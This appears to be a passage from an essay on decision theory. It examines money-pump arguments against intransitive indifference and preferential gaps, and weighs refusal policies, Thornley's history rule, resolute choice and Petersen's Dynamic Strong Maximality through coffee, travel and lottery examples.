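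A dealer can exploit these preferences with the four-offer pump for PPI. The person starts with U, and the dealer offers U less $1, then V, then W plus $1, and finally W. At the third offer, under the precaution principle, they should take W plus $1, because refusing might leave them with W, and the only other outcome is U, which they don't prefer to W plus $1. They would therefore take V at the second offer, since they prefer it to W plus $1. They also prefer U less $1 to V, so they accept the first offer and pay the dollar.

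Doody considers the money pump for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness. One difference between the two pumps described here supports this view. In the transitivity pump, the person has a strict preference to act on at both the first and second offers, whereas in the Precaution Money Pump they may take or leave the second. But both pumps use the precaution principle at the third offer, so someone who rejects that principle can resist either.

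The alternative is to give up the Never Worse Principle. Francis and Gustafsson argue against a close relative of it, using the example of someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. One gamble makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other reverses the careers and adds $1 to the salary in each case. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, but both gambles offer the same chance of each career, so neither consideration favors one gamble over the other. The extra dollar does favor the second gamble, even though the person won't prefer its result to the first gamble's, whichever way the coin lands.

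They also derive this verdict from transitivity and a principle similar to Independence. That derivation won't persuade someone who would rather give up transitivity, but the careers example doesn't depend on it. A person who reasons about the three tickets in the same way will prefer U to W, and so can have gaps without violating transitivity here.

The gaps themselves are still vulnerable to the Precaution Money Pump, but Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles. Gustafsson lists six assumptions for the pump against strict cycles and ten for the one against gaps. Three of the ten only support the precaution principle, and someone who rejects that principle can defend having gaps while still agreeing that strict cycles are irrational.

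## Does refusing trades between indifferent options avoid violating dominance?

Most money pumps against people who are indifferent between some options rely on swaps that the person could turn down. The simplest defense is to trade only for something they strictly prefer and otherwise keep what they have. As long as their strict preferences don't form a cycle, this policy stops them from paying to end up with what they already had. But it can also make them miss free improvements, and it gives them no reason to refuse trades between the three die tickets.

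### Starting with the sweetest cup

In the simple pump, a coffee drinker who has cup A and follows the policy declines the first swap because they are indifferent between A and C, so they pay nothing.

The same holds for any series of offers. If a refuser compares each offer only with what they currently have, they trade only for things they strictly prefer. Suppose they start with X and end up with X− after some trades. They strictly preferred each new item to the one before, so X− ≻ … ≻ X. But they also strictly prefer X to X−, so their preferences form a strict cycle. Without such a cycle, this kind of refuser never pays to get back something they had earlier.

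But the cycle can include sums of money. The coin-counting drinker, who lets any coin break a tie between cups that taste the same, prefers C plus 10 cents to A. Under the refusal policy, this drinker should accept that offer, and the small-bonus approach then works as before. The policy protects only people who stay indifferent when a small payment is added to one option, such as the traveller choosing between Florida and California with an extra dollar attached to one of them.

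### Starting with the least sweet cup

Suppose the drinker starts with cup B. Someone offers to swap it for C and, if the drinker accepts, to swap C for A. Both swaps are free. The drinker ranks B and C equally and refuses such trades, so they keep B, although they could have had A. They would have accepted A in a direct swap for B.

Dominance backward induction, which forbids a choice that might turn out worse than another and could not turn out better, doesn't allow this refusal:

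1. At the second offer, A and C tie, so I might end up with either.
2. At the first offer, B is no better than C and worse than A, so I must accept C.

A drinker makes a mistake by their own standards if they stay with B, but not if they accept C and keep it, since they prefer no other cup to C.

A refuser could answer that they know they would also decline the second swap, so accepting the first would get them only C, which is no better than B. That prediction is correct, but only because they habitually refuse such swaps. If they dropped the habit, they could make both swaps, neither of which they object to, and end up with a cup they prefer to B.

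The result is worse if the refuser starts with A−. If A− ties with C, they decline C and keep A−, even though they could have got A for free. This result is dominated, because A− is A minus a fee. The coin-counting drinker avoids it because they prefer C to A− and so accept the first swap. But if the traveller has California and is offered Florida, then California plus $1, they keep California and miss the dollar. So the people the refusal policy protects from paying are largely the same people it can leave with a dominated result.

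The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once recommended that agents refuse trades between options when they have no preference between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that an agent following this policy can miss a free improvement.

Nobody has exploited the refuser in Gustafsson's sense, however, because the refuser turned down every offer and kept what they had. Gustafsson has good reason not to treat every missed gain as a fault. Suppose someone keeps offering you a little more money, without end. You may stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later, so even someone with faultless preferences must pass up a sure gain.

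That excuse applies only to an infinite series of offers, and the refuser faces just two. Anyone with a transitive ranking who preferred A to B could easily have got A. Missing out on A is a drawback of the policy, but it is a weaker objection to someone's preferences than their willingness to pay for nothing.

### Refusing to trade tickets

The refusal policy doesn't help with the die tickets, because the drinker isn't indifferent between them. Statewise dominance requires L₁ ≻ L₂, L₂ ≻ L₃ and L₃ ≻ L₁. A refuser who has these preferences and starts with L₁ will therefore swap it for L₃, swap L₃ for L₂, and then pay a few cents to get L₁ back, all without violating the policy.

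A short-sighted refuser does better in the Upfront Money Pump. They decline to pay for L₁, decline L₂, and then swap L₁ for L₃ without charge. But a refuser who looks ahead pays at the start, because they see that they would otherwise end up with L₂.

A refuser could still decline to trade tickets. Suppose they have L₂ and turn down L₁, which has a better prize in one state and equally good prizes in the other two. If they prefer L₁, they have acted against their own preference, and if they don't, their preferences violate statewise dominance. They may accept that violation, perhaps because they judge lotteries only by the chances of each prize. But then they escape the argument by rejecting statewise dominance rather than by refusing trades.

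The conflict can arise without a trade. If the drinker must choose between L₁ and L₂ and has neither to begin with, a policy of keeping what one has does not apply.

### Inertia in economics

Economists call a similar habit status quo maintenance, or inertia. In the 1980s, Truman Bewley proposed it for people who cannot settle on a single estimate of the odds. They consider a range of probabilities and prefer one bet to another only if it is better on every probability in the range. Otherwise they have no preference and keep what they have.

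Bewley's agent has preferential gaps, not ties. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, also uses unchanging preferences to explain why people hold on to what they own. Behavioral economists usually say that owning something changes a person's preferences, which treats the person as a different agent for each set of possessions. Mandler objects that we then can't judge whether a decision makes someone better or worse off. If preferences are incomplete, they can stay the same while the person declines to trade between options separated by a preferential gap.

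Someone who refuses to trade between options when they prefer neither can appear to have intransitive preferences. Suppose a person has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make them prefer it to the album. When they have the egg, they won't swap it for the album. When they have the album, they won't swap it for the egg plus a dollar. But they will always swap the egg for the egg plus a dollar. If we treated each choice as a strict preference, we would get a cycle, although the person's actual preferences contain none. The title of Mandler (2005), *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, describes this pattern.

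An agent who is truly indifferent between options shouldn't need to refuse trades between them to avoid violating dominance. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler 2009) defines indifference so that trading among indifferent options never leads to an inferior outcome, whereas trading among options that the agent's preferences leave unranked can. An observer can't distinguish indifference from incompleteness by watching a single choice.

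Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, states the test more simply. A person is indifferent between two options if exactly the same things are better than each and the same things are worse than each. The coffee drinker's ties fail this test. A is better than B but not better than C, so the drinker isn't indifferent between B and C. B is worse than A but not worse than C, so the drinker isn't indifferent between A and C either. On this definition, the drinker's preferences have gaps, and refusing to trade across them makes sense for the same reason as Bewley's inertia.

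Someone who believes in intransitive indifference can't accept the definition, because it makes indifference transitive. If X and Y have the same better and worse options, and so do Y and Z, then so must X and Z. But they need the refusal policy because swapping options they call equal can leave them worse off, which is a good reason to wonder whether they really regard those options as equal.

Other defenses of inertia also concern gaps. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* recommends it as a reasonable habit for people who regard some options as incommensurate in value. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain how it can be rational to maintain the status quo and to consider sunk costs. Under either proposal, an agent can still miss free improvements. For example, someone who has the egg and declines to swap it for the album may never get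 the egg plus a dollar.

### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley proposed a more flexible rule, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. He was responding to the claim that advanced AI systems must have complete preferences because they could otherwise be exploited, but a person can follow the rule just as well.

Unlike the refusal policy, this history rule allows swaps between tied options. A drinker with cup A may exchange it for C, but may not then exchange C for B, because they have given up A and prefer A to B. They keep C and have paid nothing.

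Thornley gives a proof that the rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming, can use backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z:

1. If the agent goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Otherwise they would have foreseen the loss and taken X.
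2. Suppose the rule excludes Y because X ≻ Y. The agent must then choose Z.
3. Choosing Z goes against the agent's preferences only if Y ≻ Z.
4. But if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z by transitivity. Y and Z are then both worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

The fourth step uses the strict-strict rule, which PII preferences obey. The proof therefore covers the original coffee drinker choosing among only the three cups, and the traveller choosing between trips with small sums attached. It doesn't cover the coin-counting drinker, whose strict preferences form a cycle once money is involved, or choices between die tickets for anyone who accepts statewise dominance.

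PPI preferences conflict directly with the strict-strict rule. Suppose the drinker with the doctor's limit, who has A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, turns down A and then faces a choice between B and C. The rule forbids taking B, because they turned down A, which they prefer to B. But they also prefer B to C, so they must either break the rule or act against their preference. They can avoid the problem by taking A at the start, and by backward induction they should do so if they expect to choose B later.

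### The history rule against the pump for PPI

The proof gives no guarantee for PPI preferences, but the history rule can still block the Strict-Preference Money Pump. In that pump, a drinker with cup A is offered, in order, A less 20 cents (A−), B, C plus 10 cents (C+) and C. The pump works only if the drinker takes C+ at the third offer.

Suppose that C+ still ties with A. Working backwards, the history rule gives these results:

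| Offer | What the drinker has already turned down | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4. C, or keep A | A−, B and C+ | Only keeping A, because C is worse than C+ |
| 3. C+, or go on | A− and B | Only going on, because C+ is worse than B |
| 2. B, or go on | A− | Only going on, because B is worse than A− |
| 1. A−, or go on | Nothing | Either, but going on leads to A, which is better than A− |

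The drinker keeps cup A and pays nothing. They never act against a strict preference, because A ties with both C and C+ and is better than B and A−. So transitive strict preferences are enough to make the rule safe, but not always necessary.

The result depends on the 10 cents not breaking the tie. If the drinker prefers C+ to A, their preferences contain the strict cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C+, C+ ≻ A. After turning down C+, they can choose neither A nor C. They also can't take C+ after turning down B, or B after turning down A−. They can obey the rule throughout only by accepting the first offer and paying the 20 cents.

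The history rule has similar trouble with the tickets. In the Upfront Money Pump, a drinker who has turned down L₂ may not take L₃, so they must keep L₁ even though they prefer L₃. They avoid the fee only by choosing the statewise dominated ticket.

The rule also depends only on past choices. A drinker who has B and declines C has not yet been able to turn down A, so the rule lets them keep B. Thornley later described a broader policy, the Caprice Rule, under which an agent who sees that two trades lead to something better makes at least the first trade. For ties, dominance backward induction gives the same result.

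### Is an earlier refusal a sunk cost?

When the drinker in the four-offer pump chooses between A and C, C+ is no longer available. Gustafsson regards the lost chance to have it as a sunk cost, like money already spent. By separability, only what the drinker can still get should matter, and the drinker is indifferent between A and C.

Gustafsson considers a reply based on forward induction, in which people assume that their earlier choices were rational. Turning down C+ would have been foolish if the drinker was going to take C. So if turning it down was rational, the drinker must now choose A. Gustafsson answers that the reply doesn't explain why the drinker should care, when choosing between A and C, whether an earlier choice was rational.

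But the history rule isn't much like the usual sunk-cost fallacy. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket does something they would rather not do. The drinker who keeps A gives up nothing they prefer, because the past affects their choice only when their preferences don't settle it.

Gustafsson accepts that people can follow a plan whenever they have no preference against it without violating separability. The conflict with separability arises if rationality requires them to follow it. The same is true of the policy of refusing trades between indifferent options. A drinker who has A and another who has C can each end up with either cup, and a rule requiring them to end up with different cups would make the right choice depend on how they reached it.

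Thornley's claim was about what agents will actually do, and a reliable habit is enough to support such a claim. An agent who always keeps A when indifferent won't pay, whether or not rationality requires this. That leaves open Gustafsson's question of which choices are rational.

### How much resolve does it take?

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan at the start and later carries it out because they adopted it. The job candidate with a strict cycle could plan to refuse every offer from the dean, and so keep contract A. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways to be resolute and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments:

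- The agent follows the plan even when they prefer to depart from it. He replies that it is irrational to choose against a preference that already takes everything they care about into account.
- The agent changes their preferences to fit the plan. But if they must give up their original preferences to be safe, there was presumably something wrong with those preferences.
- The agent becomes unable to depart from the plan. He replies that adopting a plan doesn't remove that ability. If it did, it would be an extra option, and the original pump doesn't include one.
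- The agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs the others. He replies that the agent's overall preferences should already include it.
- The agent cares whether they stick to the plan, so that keeping A as planned is a different outcome from just keeping A. He thinks it irrational to care about a past decision for its own sake.
- The agent follows the plan unless they prefer not to.

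The candidate needs one of the first five, because they strictly prefer C to A at the last offer and the sixth won't make them keep A. The traveller needs only the sixth, because following the plan only requires them to choose between options they rank equally. The first five objections therefore do little to weaken the history rule.

Gustafsson objects to the sixth that the reason for the original plan may no longer apply. The drinker ruled out a plan that ended with C only because a better option, C+, would be available, and C+ is gone by the time they choose between A and C. He may be right, but a drinker who would regret losing the 10 cents can still choose to keep A.

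### Would the refuser be better off with other preferences?

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have a more practical objection to the refusal policy. They argue that an agent who follows it can often do better by agreeing in advance to act on a complete ranking. In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them like the new one more. They score three of the toppings as follows:

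| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about how anchovy compares with each of these, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either one. If we treat those disagreements as ties, the pair has PII preferences, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as B and anchovy as C.

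Suppose that on half of evenings they have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. John vetoes the first kind of swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's average score rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5.

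If one kind of evening is more common, they can give up a veto only some of the time. They then eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such agents have an incentive to sign this kind of contract, and that they then behave as if they had a complete and transitive ranking. A coffee drinker could make the same bargain with themselves, getting C as often as before and A in place of some of the cups of B.

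Thornley replies that this is an argument against refusing trades without looking ahead. An agent who can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni will make the first swap without any contract. An agent who can't see this won't know they have missed anything, so they have no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. They suggest this could describe a case where a designer, or a process such as evolution, shapes an agent's preferences beforehand.

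Thornley adds that committing to a ranking helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing A means missing A+, and half the time, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

### When the next offer is uncertain

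Wentworth replied that agents can plan ahead without knowing exactly which offers they will get. Thornley answers by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the traveller has California and can swap it for Florida. If they swap, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will then offer them California plus $1 for Florida. Swapping therefore gives them a lottery between California plus $1 and Florida. If there is a gap between Florida and California, they need not prefer this lottery to California, so keeping California need not be a mistake. The rule that would make it a mistake never counts a gap as a disadvantage, and it produces cyclic preferences.

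Thornley's answer is about gaps, and it doesn't work for ties. If the traveller really is indifferent between the trips, we can compare swapping with keeping California in each state:

- If the offer comes, they get California plus $1 instead of California, which is better.
- If it doesn't come, they get Florida instead of California, which ties.

Statewise dominance therefore requires the traveller to swap, even if the chance of the offer is one in a million. A traveller who follows the refusal policy keeps California and so chooses a statewise dominated plan, although the case involves no die or ticket. To defend this choice, they have to give up statewise dominance or deny that the trips tie.

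### A theorem that leaves out ties

Sami Petersen proves a more general result that supports Thornley's position on gaps. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses between whole plans. They first eliminate every plan whose result they like less than another available result, then any plan that ties with an eliminated one. They also avoid any plan that was earlier a worse choice than one of the remaining plans. Petersen shows that an agent who follows this rule never has to act against their preferences and never knowingly ends up with less than another plan would have given them. He extends the result to choices that involve chance.

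The theorem assumes Strong Acyclicity, which rules out any loop of weak preferences that contains a strict one, so it doesn't cover PPI or PII. For the coffee drinker's three cups, Petersen's rule eliminates B because A is better, then C because it ties with B, and then A because it ties with C, which leaves no permissible option. If the drinker has gaps instead of ties, the rule eliminates only B, and they may choose either A or C.

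Wentworth objects that an agent who commits to a plan at the start will from then on act as if they had complete preferences. Petersen answers that the choice doesn't reveal a preference, because an agent who took one of two incomparable options might take the other if offered both again. His original article makes a similar point about a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. He allows that options the agent hadn't thought of can sometimes settle such a choice. Even then, if we group together options the agent can compare with one another, the rule leaves at least one option from each group open.

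The following table compares three policies for someone with PII preferences whose ties survive small payments. The third column concerns someone who starts with B and can reach A through C. The fourth assumes they accept the preferences between tickets that statewise dominance requires.

| Policy | Paying for what they already had | Reaching A from B | Trading the die tickets | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
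| Refusal policy | Never pays, unless strict preferences form a cycle | Keeps B | Pays in the simple pump | Kept as a habit, broken as a requirement |
| Dominance backward induction | Can pay in the four-offer pumps | Ends with A or C | Pays in the Upfront Money Pump | Kept |
| History rule with dominance backward induction | Doesn't pay in the four-offer pumps | Ends with A or C | Avoids paying by choosing a statewise dominated ticket | Kept as a habit, broken as a requirement |
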